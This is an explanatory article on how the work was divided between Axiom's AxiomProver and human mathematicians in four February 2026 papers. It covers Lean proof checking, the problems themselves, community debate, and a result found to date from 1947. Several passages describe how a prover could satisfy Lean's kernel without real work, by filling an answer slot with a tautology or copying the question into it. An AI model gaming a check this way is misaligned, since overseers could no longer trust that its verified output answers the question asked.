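# Who did what in Axiom's February 2026 mathematics results: AxiomProver and the human mathematicians

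## Axiom, its prover and the four papers

AxiomProver is an AI system that tries to prove mathematical statements in a form that a computer can check. It belongs to Axiom Math, a company in Palo Alto, California. In early February 2026, Axiom posted four papers on arXiv, where mathematicians share their work before journals review it. The company presented each paper's main result as the solution to an open problem, with a proof that AxiomProver had found.

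People wrote and signed all four papers. They also had to choose each problem and put it into words before the system started. The division of work between the people and the system varies from paper to paper. To understand it, readers need to know a little about the company, more about computer-checked proof, and what the four problems were.

### The company and its system

Carina Hong founded Axiom in 2025, according to YesPress' company profile *Axiom*. The number theorist Ken Ono is its founding mathematician, and the company raised $200 million in March 2026 at a valuation of $1.6 billion, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals*. The team list in Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* has eleven engineers, two leads for the prover, five mathematicians (Evan Chen, Ben Eltschig, Kenny Lau, Ono and Jujian Zhang) and three leaders (Hong, Hugh Leather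 and Shubho Sengupta).

In the same document Axiom describes AxiomProver as an autonomous "multi-agent ensemble theorem prover" for Lean, the programming language in which it writes its proofs. "Multi-agent" normally means that several AI processes share a task and exchange results, and "ensemble" that a system pools the attempts of several models or methods. Axiom has published very little beyond that phrase, and its accounts of the February results do not explain which language models the system uses, how the agents divide the work, or how they were trained. *MerLean-Prover* (2026), a paper about a competing system, cites a technical report for Aristotle, Harmonic's prover, but for Axiom it cites a post on Axiom's website.

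In December 2025 Axiom ran AxiomProver on the Putnam, a notoriously hard contest for North American undergraduates. The system solved eight of the twelve problems by the end of the competition and the other four in the following days. Axiom published the proofs, which ran from 340 to 2,054 lines, and reported that the quickest took 43 minutes and the slowest 518. It also reported that the system used between 249,000 and 21 million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) per problem. Research problems can take longer. Ono told Axios that the system sometimes worked for roughly 24 hours before completing a proof.

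Axiom has also disclosed the system's inputs and outputs. A person supplies a problem, either in ordinary mathematical prose or in Lean. If the problem is in prose, AxiomProver first writes a Lean version in a file called problem.lean, then tries to write a complete proof in a second file, solution.lean. *Chebyshev quotients, Demazure multiplicities, and Dyck-path models* (2026), a later paper for which the system did this, describes the two files this way in an appendix. A run is one use of the system, from receiving its input files to returning its output.

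The February results came early in the company's short history and are small compared with what followed. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that its engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days in October and produced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, about 43.1 million lines long. Many entries in Axiom Math's *Selected publications* from the autumn of 2026 report that the company's mathematicians proved the theorem and AxiomProver put the proof into Lean, which also differs from the arrangement in February.

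### What it means to check a proof in Lean

A mathematician would prove in one line that the sum of two even numbers is even. If the numbers are 2m and 2n, their sum is 2(m + n), which is even. This is an informal proof, which counts as correct when competent readers agree that it is. It doesn't state that m and n are whole numbers or that the 2 can be taken outside the bracket, because any reader can supply those details.

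Lean is a programming language for definitions, theorems and proofs, strict enough that a computer can check every step. To formalize something is to translate it from ordinary mathematical prose into Lean. Here is the small theorem, without its proof:

```lean
import Mathlib

theorem sum_of_evens (a b : ℕ)
    (ha : ∃ m, a = 2 * m) (hb : ∃ n, b = 2 * n) :
    ∃ k, a + b = 2 * k := by
  sorry
```

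The symbol ℕ stands for the natural numbers and ∃ for "there exists". In words: let a and b be natural numbers; suppose (call this ha) that a is twice some m, and suppose (hb) that b is twice some n; then a + b is twice some k. The word `sorry` is Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. What stands above it is the formal statement, and AxiomProver's problem.lean is a file of this sort. For the formal proof one replaces `sorry` with instructions:

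```lean
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨n, hn⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨m + n, by rw [hm, hn, Nat.mul_add]⟩
```

The first two lines take the numbers m and n out of the assumptions. The third gives m + n as the k that the theorem requires, then proves the equation by substituting 2m for a and 2n for b and applying the rule for multiplying out a bracket. Replacing m + n with m * n in that line makes Lean reject the file.

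Lean is a large program, and a fault in it could in principle let a bad proof through. Its designers therefore had a small core program, the kernel, make the final check. Lean's logic treats a statement as a type and a proof as an object of that type, just as 7 is an object of the type "natural number". Instructions such as `obtain` and `rw` only build the object. The kernel then checks the finished object and accepts it if its type matches the statement. This check is the same whether a professor, a student or an AI system wrote the instructions, and however many failed attempts came before. The kernel itself has had a soundness bug, the kind of error that can let a false statement pass, as *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) mentions on Xena, a blog for mathematicians who are learning Lean.

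The line `import Mathlib` loads Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics already written in Lean. New proofs build on this library, so its coverage limits what anyone can formalize in reasonable time. Research-level proofs often need concepts that the library does not yet contain, as Ganesh (2026) points out in *AIProver*, a paper on the automatic translation of proofs.

The kernel cannot check whether the formal statement is the one people had in mind. Xena gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is different from cⁿ. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement. But in Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false and no proof of it will pass. A mistake that makes the statement true but too easy is more worrying, because the kernel will accept a correct proof of the wrong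 theorem.

A formal proof of a research result is also far longer than the informal one. Chen, Cummins and colleagues (2026) report in *Almost All Primes Are Partially Regular*, one of the four February papers, that AxiomProver's solution.lean is about 3,500 lines long. More than 1,000 of those lines prove a consequence of the classical von Staudt–Clausen theorem that the paper cites from a textbook.

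### The four problems

Outsiders noticed the papers within days. Someone asked about the news on the Lean community's discussion forum, in Nguyễn's thread *AxiomProver solves an open problem* (2026), and David Michael Roberts replied on 7 February that four papers in fact mentioned the system. The papers come from different parts of mathematics, but all of them involve some number theory.

The parity paper is *Parity of k-differentials in genus zero and one*. A k-differential gives a surface, in this case a sphere or a doughnut, a geometry that is flat except at certain marked points. Some k-differentials are labelled even or odd, and the problem is to work out the label from the behaviour at the marked points. Dawei Chen, a geometer at Boston College, and Quentin Gendron had already solved this in *Towards a classification of connected components of the strata of k-differentials* (2021),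 but their answer depended on an unproved statement about whole numbers, which they called "amusing". The parity paper proves that statement. Chen is one of its authors, alongside four of Axiom's mathematicians.

The Fel paper and its Lean files are both titled *Fel's conjecture on syzygies of numerical semigroups*. Coins worth 3 and 5 can pay every whole amount except 1, 2, 4 and 7, and mathematicians call such a set of payable amounts a numerical semigroup. Leonid Fel conjectured a formula that computes certain algebraic measurements of the set directly from the coin values and the missing amounts. The measurements concern syzygies, which Axiom Math's *Proof of Concept* (2026) explains as "relations among relations", the constraints that remain after one writes down the obvious equations.

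*Dead Ends in Square-Free Digit Walks*, by Chen, Cummins and colleagues (2026), is about how rare dead ends are among whole numbers. A whole number is square-free if no square larger than 1 divides it, so 51 qualifies and 56, which is 4 × 14, does not. A dead end is a square-free number that stops being square-free whichever digit one writes after it. About 1.3 in every billion numbers are dead ends, and one known example is the eighteen-digit number 231546210170694222. The problem grew out of a 2024 paper by Steven Miller and four co-authors, who asked whether one can keep adding digits forever and have the number stay square-free. That larger question is still open. It turned out that L. Mirsky had already obtained the formula for the rarity of dead ends in 1947.

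The regular-primes paper builds on Ernst Kummer's nineteenth-century work on Fermat's Last Theorem. Kummer proved the theorem for every prime exponent p that is regular, meaning that p does not divide the numerator of any of the fractions called Bernoulli numbers, up to a point in the list that depends on p. Chen and colleagues study a weaker test that checks the list only up to slightly less than the square root of p. They prove that almost all primes pass, in the sense that the share of primes up to X that fail shrinks towards zero as X grows. They also combine their result with deep results from the literature to draw consequences for other parts of number theory. Axiom Math's *Primes*, a post for general readers, links their result to Fermat's "350-year-old question".

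### From a problem to a paper

Five stages lie between an open question and a finished paper of this kind: choosing, stating, finding, checking and writing.

Choosing which question to give the system depends partly on mathematical interest and partly on feasibility, because a problem that needs a lot of mathematics missing from Mathlib makes a poor test.

People write the problem in ordinary mathematical prose, and in these experiments AxiomProver then turned it into a formal statement. How people word the problem, including whether they give the expected answer, changes the task left for AxiomProver.

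In the finding stage, the system looks for an argument that settles the question. AxiomProver's search ends in a formal proof, although in the parity paper that proof covers only part of the argument.

Kenny Lau's appendix to *A quadratic form generalization of rational dinv* (2026) shows how a reader can do the mechanical part of checking a proof with AXLE, a free tool from Axiom. The reader pastes problem.lean into one field and solution.lean into another, and the tool checks that the second file proves what the first left open without changing any definitions. A person who can read both the formal statement and the natural-language one still has to check that they match.

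For the February papers, the human authors worked from AxiomProver's output and wrote the text themselves. Writing up a result lets other mathematicians learn from it, because a Lean file of several thousand lines does little to explain why a theorem is true or why it matters.

In December 2026 the four papers stand as follows.

| Paper | Problem | Who posed it | What AxiomProver formalized | Present status |
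|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Even or odd label of k-differentials on a sphere or doughnut | Chen and Gendron | The combinatorial identity at the core of the proof | Proved; the 2021 answer no longer depends on a conjecture |
| Fel | Formula for syzygy measurements of a numerical semigroup | Leonid Fel | The whole conjecture | Proved |
| Dead ends | How rare dead ends are among whole numbers | Axiom's authors, following Miller and co-authors | The density formula for every number base | Known since Mirsky (1947); Axiom will not submit the paper to a journal |
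| Regular primes | How many primes pass the first part of Kummer's test | Axiom's authors | The main theorem, without its consequences | Proved; Axiom Math links to a journal version |

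## Choosing the problems

People chose all four problems. AxiomProver works on the statement someone gives it, and Axiom doesn't claim that the system proposed any of the February questions. A geometer who needed the answer for his own research brought one of them to Ono. Fel's conjecture belonged to a line of work on which Ono and Fel had just published together. Axiom's mathematicians framed the other two questions, starting from older ones in number theory.

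Axiom presented all four as open problems. An open problem is ordinarily a question that somebody has posed and nobody has answered, so one can check whether each question appeared in print before Axiom took it up and whether it really had no answer. The definition doesn't require that other people have tried to answer it, but it helps to know whether they did, because a question that many specialists have failed to answer is a much better test of a new prover than one that only the person who posed it has considered.

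### The parity conjecture

For even k, mathematicians could already determine the even-or-odd label of a k-differential from its behaviour at the marked points. The odd case was harder. According to *Parity of k-differentials in genus zero and one* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), Dawei Chen and Gendron worked through a series of geometric arguments in the appendix to their classification paper and arrived at a counting question.

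Chen and Gendron's conjecture concerns an odd number k and another whole number n, where neither n nor n + 1 shares a factor with k. They counted the pairs of positive whole numbers (b₁, b₂), neither larger than (k − 1)/2, that add up to at least (k + 1)/2 and for which b₂ leaves the same remainder as n × b₁ after division by k. For k = 7, n = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 give 2, 0, 2, 0 and 2 pairs. For k = 5, n = 1, 2 and 3 give one pair each. They conjectured that k alone decides whether the number of pairs is even or odd, and that it is even exactly when (k + 1)/4 rounded down is even. That value is 2 for k = 7 and 1 for k = 5. Their numerical evidence supported this, but they had no proof.

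In January 2026 Dawei Chen told Ono about the conjecture at the Joint Mathematics Meetings, a large annual conference in the United States. The paper with the proof is dated 4 February.

Of the four problems, this one best fits the definition of an open problem. Chen and Gendron published the conjecture in a journal in 2022, and Chen also co-wrote the paper that settles it, so he would presumably have heard of an earlier solution. It's less clear who had tried to settle it. Chen and colleagues call the decisive step "elusive" and say nobody had noticed it before, which suggests that Chen and Gendron had looked for something like it. They don't mention attempts by anyone else. The conjecture appeared in an appendix to a 70-page geometry paper, where few number theorists would have come across it, and the tool that settled it (the Jacobi symbol) is standard in number theory. Part of the human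 work was bringing the question from geometry to number theory.

### Fel's conjecture and the reach of Mathlib

Fel's conjecture concerns an infinite list of measurements, K₀, K₁, K₂ and so on, defined for any numerical semigroup. Fel worked out the first four by direct calculation. K₀ is the number of missing amounts plus (s − 1)/2, where s is the sum of the coin values. Coins of 3 and 5 leave four amounts missing, so K₀ = 4 + (8 − 1)/2 = 7.5. The formulas for K₁, K₂ and K₃ are longer, but they all use polynomials from the same family, T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on. In a paper published in 2022, Fel conjectured that these polynomials give every later measurement in the same way.

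Fel had also made two conjectures about the polynomials alone. According to the introduction to *Fel's conjecture on syzygies of numerical semigroups*, Tewodros Amdeberhan, Fel and Ono proved both by linking the polynomials to series in Srinivasa Ramanujan's Lost Notebook. They published the proofs in the 2026 volume of the *Journal of Combinatorial Theory*. Only the conjectured formula for the measurements remained unproved. Axiom hasn't said who suggested it for the experiment, but Ono clearly knew both the subject and Fel.

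Axiom Math explained its choice in its 5 February post. The team wanted an unresolved question from the research literature, in a central area of mathematics, that recent work had made timely. They also wanted it to be close enough to known theory that a neat formula ought to exist.

The team also wanted to be able to formalize Fel's conjecture. A full treatment of syzygies in Lean would first require someone to build a good deal of algebra. The team expected that a proof could avoid this, because one can compute Fel's measurements from a single polynomial (1 − z¹⁵ for coins of 3 and 5) without mentioning syzygies. In an appendix to *Fel's conjecture on syzygies of numerical semigroups*, they write that they "didn't want to worry about gaps in Mathlib".

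The dead-ends paper likewise says that its problem was chosen because it seemed within reach of the library as it stood. For the other two problems, Axiom limited the task instead. In the parity experiment, the team asked for a Lean proof of only one part of the argument, which spared the system the extra work of proving two classical lemmas. The regular-primes paper takes the deep theorems behind its corollaries from the literature, and its authors asked AxiomProver only for the main theorem.

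This is a sensible way to run an early test. But the four successes were on problems that the team expected to be feasible, so they don't show how often the system would succeed on problems that somebody else picked.

### The debate over Fel's conjecture

Axiom promoted the Fel result more than the others, and Lean users soon argued over how much it mattered. On 7 February, Nguyễn opened a thread on the Lean forum by asking whether the problem was "really a big deal". Thomas Browning thought Axiom's announcement on X was "slightly overhyped". He had found six citations of the paper that contains the conjecture, five from papers Fel had written alone and one from Axiom.

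Much of the argument was about the announcement's phrase "theory-building" mathematics. Bryan Wang asked what it meant. Timothy Chow traced it to Timothy Gowers's essay about two cultures in mathematics, those who mainly solve problems and those who mainly build theories. Chow guessed that Axiom wanted to distinguish Fel's conjecture from the problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, some of which AI systems had already solved. He saw no sharp line between the two kinds of work. For him, theory building would mean introducing a new concept on the scale of Alexander Grothendieck's schemes, which changed the foundations of algebraic geometry. He complained that the announcement seemed to use a conjecture's subject area to decide whether it counted as theory building. The same complaint applies to the blog post, in which Axiom Math calls Fel's conjecture "mathematically central" because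 of the fields it touches.

Adam Topaz first reported that the Lean proof was "very very very far" from theory building. He then noticed that he had opened the wrong repository, the one for the parity paper. The right file was less elementary and used Mathlib's material on Bernoulli numbers. It needs only a few library modules, none of them on syzygies, which fits what Axiom had expected when it chose the problem. Topaz did not withdraw his earlier rejection of the "theory-building" label, but he ended by calling the proof "pretty impressive" for an AI.

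Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London and a prominent advocate of Lean, also disliked the label. He said that AxiomProver had solved a problem so that Fel could build a theory. But he defended the result against people who might call it easy because the proof is short. He wrote that a machine had solved the problem without human involvement, and that humanity now knew something it had not seemed to know before. He suggested that anyone who thought the conjecture easy should try to prove it without looking at the published proof.

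Chow was more cautious about difficulty. He thought it was usually very hard to judge a problem until many people had attempted it, and it wasn't clear that anyone except Fel had worked on this one. He warned against declaring a problem easy as soon as somebody finds a short solution, since the solution may have been hard to find. He also allowed that the proof might have required a wider range of concepts and earlier results than the Erdős problems had. A problem can be hard because it requires great ingenuity or because it requires a large store of existing knowledge, and Chow took Axiom to be claiming the second kind of difficulty. He concluded that there wasn't enough evidence to call Fel's conjecture either hard or easy.

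That still seems right. Browning's count is good evidence that few people paid attention to the conjecture, but it doesn't show how hard the problem was. Nobody in the thread disputed that Fel had posed the question in print, and nobody produced an earlier proof. So it was an open problem, though probably one that very few people had spent any time on.

### A new theorem about regular primes

In the abstract of the regular-primes paper, Chen and colleagues write that AxiomProver worked from a statement of "the conjecture". The word suggests that someone had conjectured the theorem earlier, but they don't say who. In the introduction, they themselves ask whether some partial form of regularity holds for almost all primes.

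They do mention two older, related conjectures. The Kummer–Vandiver conjecture, which dates back to a letter Kummer wrote in 1849, concerns every odd prime, and the new theorem yields a weak form of it for almost all primes. In 1964, Carl Ludwig Siegel conjectured that about 39% of primes are irregular, meaning that they fail Kummer's full test.

The usual argument for Siegel's figure assumes that a prime p has an independent one-in-p chance of dividing the numerator of each Bernoulli fraction. For a prime near one million, the full test covers about 500,000 fractions, so the prime fails half a time on average and has about a 61% chance of passing. The weaker test in the regular-primes paper stops after about 130 fractions, so by the same reasoning the chance of failure is roughly one in 7,500, and it shrinks further for larger primes. Anyone who accepted Siegel's reasoning would have expected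 the theorem to be true, whether or not they ever wrote it down, but nobody seems to have had a proof.

The exact wording of the theorem also suggests that whoever framed it had a method in mind and knew how much it could prove. The lottery argument would have supported a much bolder conjecture. The theorem's test covers the Bernoulli numbers up to √p divided by (log p)^α, where α can be any number greater than 1/2, and the theorem bounds the number of failing primes up to X by a constant times X/(log X)^(2α). There are about X/log X primes up to X, so the bound is useful only if 2α is greater than 1, which is exactly the condition on α.

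Chen and colleagues call the theorem new "to the best of our knowledge" and describe the methods as standard for experts in analytic number theory. They showed an earlier version to three number theorists, including Ken Ribet, who completed the proof of one of the main theorems their corollaries depend on. This gives some assurance that the result was not already well known. But the solvers posed the question themselves, and experts could attack it with standard methods, so it was an open problem only in a weak sense, and "new theorem" is a better description.

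### Dead ends and a paper from 1947

The dead-ends problem began with a larger question, whether one can append digits for ever and stay square-free. Miller, Peng and colleagues couldn't settle it in *Walking to Infinity Along Some Number Theory sequences* (2020, published in the journal *Integers* in 2024), so they studied a random model. About 61% of whole numbers are square-free (the exact share is 6/π²), and the model treats each new number as square-free with that probability, independently of the others. In the model, an endless walk of this kind exists from any starting point with a probability of at least 99.99%, so they expected endless walks to exist among the actual square-free numbers too. They gave the eighteen-digit dead end to show that someone who appends digits carelessly can still get stuck.

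Axiom's mathematicians asked how rare dead ends really are, a question Miller and colleagues had not asked. In the random model, a number is a dead end if it is square-free and none of its ten extensions is, which happens about 5.2 times in 100,000. The true figure is about 40,000 times smaller.

The model goes wrong because the ten extensions of a number are consecutive, so whether one is divisible by a square is not independent of the others. If the original number is square-free, 4 can divide at most three of its extensions, and 9, 25 and every larger square of a prime can divide at most one each. For all ten to fail, at least five must therefore be divisible by different squares of primes from 49 upwards, and multiples of so many of these squares very rarely fall within ten consecutive numbers.

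This was a reasonable test problem because it had a definite answer, which the earlier paper had got badly wrong, and the mathematics it needed was elementary enough for Mathlib. After the authors posted their own paper, Kannan Soundararajan, a number theorist at Stanford, told them that Mirsky had obtained the result in 1947. They added a notice to the paper and announced that they would not submit it to a journal.

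Mirsky's five-page paper is titled *Note on an asymptotic formula connected with r-free integers*. An r-free integer is one that is not divisible by the r-th power of any prime, so the square-free numbers are the case r = 2. The title mentions neither digits nor walks, and a search using the 2024 paper's terms would probably not have found it. Other specialists also seem to have missed it. Mosahab, Boyyakar and colleagues, including Miller, describe Mirsky's work as "seemingly-forgotten" in a footnote to *On digit-appending walks along linear recurrences* (2026).

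The dead-end formula therefore does not meet the definition of an open problem. Nobody had posed the question in the form Axiom used, and the answer had been in a library for 79 years. The case also shows a weakness in Buzzard's defence of short AI proofs, which he made about Fel's conjecture but meant to apply to all such proofs. AxiomProver did find a formula and a proof that its users had not supplied, but the result was already known.

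The paper also didn't settle the question that Miller and his co-authors had asked. A number that isn't a dead end may still lead only to dead ends a few digits later. And a theorem about how rare dead ends are among all whole numbers doesn't establish how rare they are among the small share that a walker can reach. Miller and colleagues counted 2,568,499 eight-digit numbers reachable from a single digit through square-free numbers only. That is less than 3% of all eight-digit numbers, and the share shrinks with every further digit.

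The mathematics was correct, and the mistake was in believing that the result was new. Checking every step of the proof couldn't reveal this, because the formal statement doesn't describe novelty and the kernel has no access to journals. Lean accepts a fresh proof that the sum of two even numbers is even, though people have known this for more than two thousand years. Even if Mirsky's theorem had already been in Mathlib, the kernel would have accepted a proof that simply cited it. A search of Mathlib might then have turned up the theorem, but the library covers only a small part of the literature, so failing to find a result there is weak evidence that it's new.

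People who collect open problems in Lean have to record each problem's status separately. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public collection whose contributors label each statement, for example as `research open`. One example is a geometry conjecture that Robin Hartshorne published in 1974. If a contributor records a formal proof for a problem that still has this label, the software issues a warning. But the software only compares the label with the recorded proof, both of which people enter, so a problem whose 1947 solution had been forgotten would keep its label.

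For the other three problems, Axiom was in contact with people who were likely to know of any earlier proof. Dawei Chen was a co-author of the parity paper, Fel discussed his conjecture with the team, and Ribet read a version of the regular-primes paper. The dead-end formula had no proposer they could ask, and the person who recognized it saw it only after it was public.

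## What people wrote for the prover

Each published run of AxiomProver began with two or three small text files. One held the mathematics in ordinary prose. Another, called .environment, contained the single line "lean-4.26.0", which set the version of Lean. For two problems, people also added a one-line instruction in a file called task.md.

| Paper | File with the mathematics | Instruction in task.md | What AxiomProver returned |
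|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | task.md | The problem statement itself | problem.lean (the combinatorial identity) and solution.lean (its proof) |
| Fel | Fel_Conjecture.tex | "State and prove Fel's conjecture in Lean." | problem.lean (the conjecture) and solution.lean (its proof) |
| Dead ends | dead-ends.tex | "Read dead-ends.tex." | problem.lean (the question with the formula that answers it) and solution.lean (a proof that the formula is right) |
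| Regular primes | problem.tex | No such file listed | problem.lean (the main theorem) and solution.lean (its proof) |

The parity row covers only the run that produced the Lean proof. AxiomProver found the idea behind the proof in an earlier phase, when it was given only the conjecture. The paper lists no files for that phase.

The version line matters because Lean and Mathlib keep changing, and a proof that works in one version can fail in the next. The notes with the Lean files for *Fel's conjecture on syzygies of numerical semigroups* now give a different version, 4.34.0-rc2. That seems to come from a later update, because *FelConjecture* (2026), the files' entry in the Lean package index Reservoir, lists a release of 11 September built on that version.

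The instructions in task.md contain almost no mathematics, so nearly everything people told the system about a problem was in the problem statement. Axiom did the same in later work. For six conjectures in Axiom Math's *Reciprocals of Partition Polynomials*, the instruction was again to read a file and formalize the conjecture in it.

### The definitions in the Fel file

The instruction "State and prove Fel's conjecture in Lean" is usable only if another file explains the conjecture. According to Axiom Math, Fel_Conjecture.tex had a self-contained list of definitions covering numerical semigroups, the set of missing amounts, the Hilbert numerator (a polynomial calculated from the coins), Fel's measurements K₀, K₁, K₂ and so on, and the "defining properties" of the polynomials T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on.

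The measurements can be defined in a hard way or an easy way, and the hard way uses free resolutions. With coins worth 4, 5 and 6, one can pay 10 as 5 + 5 or 4 + 6, and 12 as 4 + 4 + 4 or 6 + 6. These two coincidences are the basic relations between the coins, and all others follow from them. There is also one relation between the two relations, at 22. Algebraists call a complete record of the relations, the relations between them, and so on, a free resolution, and the numbers 10, 12 and 22 are the degrees of the syzygies. To define the measurements this way in Lean, one first has to set up free resolutions.

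The easy way needs only polynomials and power series. It starts with a series that has one term zˢ for every payable amount s, and multiplies it by (1 − z⁴)(1 − z⁵)(1 − z⁶). Everything cancels except 1 − z¹⁰ − z¹² + z²², the Hilbert numerator. The degrees 10, 12 and 22 appear as exponents, and the calculation doesn't use syzygies.

In *Fel's conjecture on syzygies of numerical semigroups*, Axiom's mathematicians use these coefficients to define the power sums used to calculate Fel's measurements. For the coins 4, 5 and 6, the rth power sum is 10ʳ + 12ʳ − 22ʳ. Setting r = 3 gives −7,920, and dividing that by −(4 × 5 × 6) × 3!, or −720, gives K₀ = 11. Fel's formula also gives 11, since four amounts are missing (1, 2, 3 and 7) and 4 + (15 − 1)/2 = 11.

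They call this definition "somewhat ad hoc" because it doesn't refer to the number of relations at each level. The definition does lose some of that information, because a relation and a relation between relations cancel in the numerator if they have the same degree. But they would also cancel in Fel's power sums, which alternate in sign from level to level, so the loss doesn't change those sums.

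The coefficients also make it easier to get the signs right. The paper first defines the power sums through the syzygy degrees, but the printed definition has the wrong sign. It would give K₀ = −11 for the coins 4, 5 and 6. The error doesn't affect the paper's proof or worked examples, which use the coefficients, but in an input file it would have turned the conjecture into a false statement.

Axiom Math's list shows that people supplied the Hilbert numerator and a definition of the measurements. Neither the post nor the paper specifies whether that definition used the numerator's coefficients (the easier option) or the syzygy degrees. The finished proof fits the easier option, since Lean users in Nguyễn's thread found that it needs only a few Mathlib modules, none of them on free resolutions. People probably supplied the easier definition, since the team had picked the problem expecting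 to avoid free resolutions. But AxiomProver also wrote the formal statement and could have made the simplification there.

The definition of the T polynomials may have mattered more for the proof. Fel originally defined them through long alternating sums of powers. The paper instead uses a generating function, a single power series that encodes all the polynomials. The proof also writes the missing amounts and the syzygy power sums as series of this kind, then compares coefficients. Anyone who supplied the generating function had therefore done part of the translation. Axiom Math's post describes the polynomials as "defined by a generating function", so the input file may well have defined them that way too, though the phrase "defining properties" is too vague to confirm this.

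### Stating the answer or withholding it

Fel's conjecture is a complete formula, so AxiomProver only had to prove it. The formula multiplies each T polynomial by a sum of powers of the missing amounts, weights the product with a binomial coefficient, and adds up the results. Multiplying two exponential generating functions produces the same pattern, so a mathematician who saw the formula might well think of using them to prove it.

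The regular-primes theorem contains a similar clue. Apart from a constant, its bound on the number of failing primes up to X is the square of the length of the list that the test checks for primes near X. This suggests a proof that uses the list's length to count possible failures. The stated bound also meant that the system didn't have to work out how strong a theorem it could prove.

The dead-ends problem was different because it didn't give the formula to be proved. As Chen and colleagues print it, the task was to "Determine, with proof, the constant" for every number base b from 2 upwards. The constant is the share of whole numbers that are dead ends in that base, meaning that the number of dead ends up to X should be the constant times X, plus an error that becomes negligible compared with X as X grows. The wording implies that such a constant exists, but AxiomProver had to find a formula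 for it, put the formula into problem.lean and prove it correct.

A task like this allows an uninformative answer, namely that the constant is the limit, as X grows, of the number of dead ends up to X divided by X. Once the limit is proved to exist, that answer is true by definition, but it doesn't show whether dead ends are one in twenty or one in a billion. Lean would still accept it, because its kernel doesn't check whether an answer is informative.

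Yes-or-no questions have the same loophole. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026) includes a Lean version of a question linked to Erdős, with a slot for the system's answer. The system must prove that the answer holds exactly when a certain set of whole numbers has positive density. A proof with "true" or "false" in the slot would settle the question, but a system could instead copy the question into the slot. Lean would then accept a proof that the set has positive density exactly when it has positive density.

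An informative answer to the dead-ends problem should let people calculate the constant without counting dead ends. The formula in Chen and colleagues' paper does this. It has one infinite product over the primes for each possible set of digits, and adds or subtracts each product depending on whether the set has an even or odd number of digits.

Base 2 is the easiest case, since a number N has only two extensions, 2N and 2N + 1. The smallest dead end is 22, because 44 is 4 × 11 and 45 is 9 × 5. Every dead end must be even, because doubling an odd square-free number gives another square-free number. It can't be a multiple of 4 either, so only a quarter of whole numbers are candidates. About 81.06% of these candidates are square-free, and for about 64.53%, both N and 2N + 1 are square-free. The difference, 16.53%, is the share that are square-free but have no square-free extension. A quarter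 of that is about 4.13% of whole numbers, or about one in 24, which agrees with the value Chen and colleagues list.

In base 10 there are 1,024 sets of digits, but many of the products coincide, and people can calculate the distinct ones to any number of decimal places. The authors got their figure of about 1.3 dead ends per billion this way. Estimating it by counting would be slow, since dead ends occur only about once in 760 million numbers on average.

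In the dead-ends run, unlike the Fel and regular-primes runs, AxiomProver had to decide what was true as well as prove it. This also gave people more to check afterwards. According to the notes Chen and colleagues published with the Lean files, AxiomProver wrote all of problem.lean, including the answer, which it had computed. Someone therefore had to read the file to confirm that it answered the original question and that the formula was a real answer.

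### Hints about method

Besides the question and the definitions, people can give a prover hints about how to find a proof, such as a theorem to use, an intermediate step to aim for, or a paper with a similar argument. Axiom reports giving no hints in any of the four main experiments, but its statements about this differ in how much they cover.

The parity paper is the most specific about what people gave the prover. In the first phase, Chen and colleagues gave AxiomProver only the conjecture, without the geometry, any reference to Chen and Gendron's paper, or the Jacobi symbol, the tool that turned out to settle the problem. The task.md for the Lean proof contained far more help, because in it people asked for a proof of the identity that AxiomProver had found in the first phase. They also included the condition that neither n nor n + 1 shares a factor with k. AxiomProver kept this condition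 in the formal statement but marked it as unused. The proof didn't need it, so the identity holds without it.

Chen and colleagues write that AxiomProver found the dead-ends formula "without any further input" beyond the problem. In its post on Fel's conjecture, Axiom Math rules out hints "after kickoff", meaning while the system was running, but doesn't rule out help in the input files. The choice of definitions in those files therefore matters. If the file defined the T polynomials through a generating function, that definition gave the system a strong lead on the method, even though nobody had labelled it a hint.

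The other problems needed fewer definitions. A reader who knows what square-free means can understand the dead-ends problem from a few lines, and the parity conjecture is about counting pairs of whole numbers. For regular primes, Mathlib already had the Bernoulli numbers.

In the main run for the regular-primes paper, Chen and colleagues gave AxiomProver the theorem and no hints. In separate internal experiments, they supplied additional resources, including a Lean formalization of the prime number theorem, which describes how many primes there are up to a given size. AxiomProver didn't need that formalization, but in one of these experiments it proved a sharper result. The original theorem requires only that some constant work for each choice of α, and AxiomProver showed that 10 works for every α. Chen and colleagues added this improvement to the paper as a remark and published its Lean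 files in a separate folder.

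## Finding the proof for k-differentials

In a discovery phase, AxiomProver found a way to prove Chen and Gendron's conjecture. In a later phase, it proved one piece of that argument in Lean, an equation between the number of pairs and two sums. This equation is the easier piece. The idea the whole proof depends on, which Chen and colleagues call elusive, isn't in the Lean file.

### The conjecture and the geometry behind it

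As before, k is odd and at least 3, and neither n nor n + 1 shares a factor with k. Let m = (k − 1)/2. Chen and Gendron counted the pairs of whole numbers b₁ and b₂ from 1 to m that add up to at least m + 1, where b₂ is the remainder of n × b₁ after division by k. They conjectured that the number of these pairs, written Nₖ(n), has the same parity as ⌊(k + 1)/4⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down.

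For k = 19, the count is 1, 3 or 5, depending on n, but it is always odd. In the appendix to *Towards a classification of connected components of the strata of k-differentials*, Chen and Gendron checked every case up to k = 21. They also proved the case n = 1 for all k, where b₂ equals b₁ and the count is easy to write down. Chen thanks the mathematician Dubi Kelmer for conversations about the conjecture, so at least one other person had thought about it before Ono heard of it.

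The count comes from the geometry of a sphere with three marked points. A k-differential has an order at each marked point, positive at a zero and negative at a pole. On a sphere, the orders add up to −2k. When k is odd, the even-or-odd label exists only if all the orders are even. Geometers define this label using a second surface, the canonical cover, which lies over the sphere in k layers. On the cover, the k-differential becomes the k-th power of an ordinary differential. The label is the parity of the dimension of a certain space of functions on the cover.

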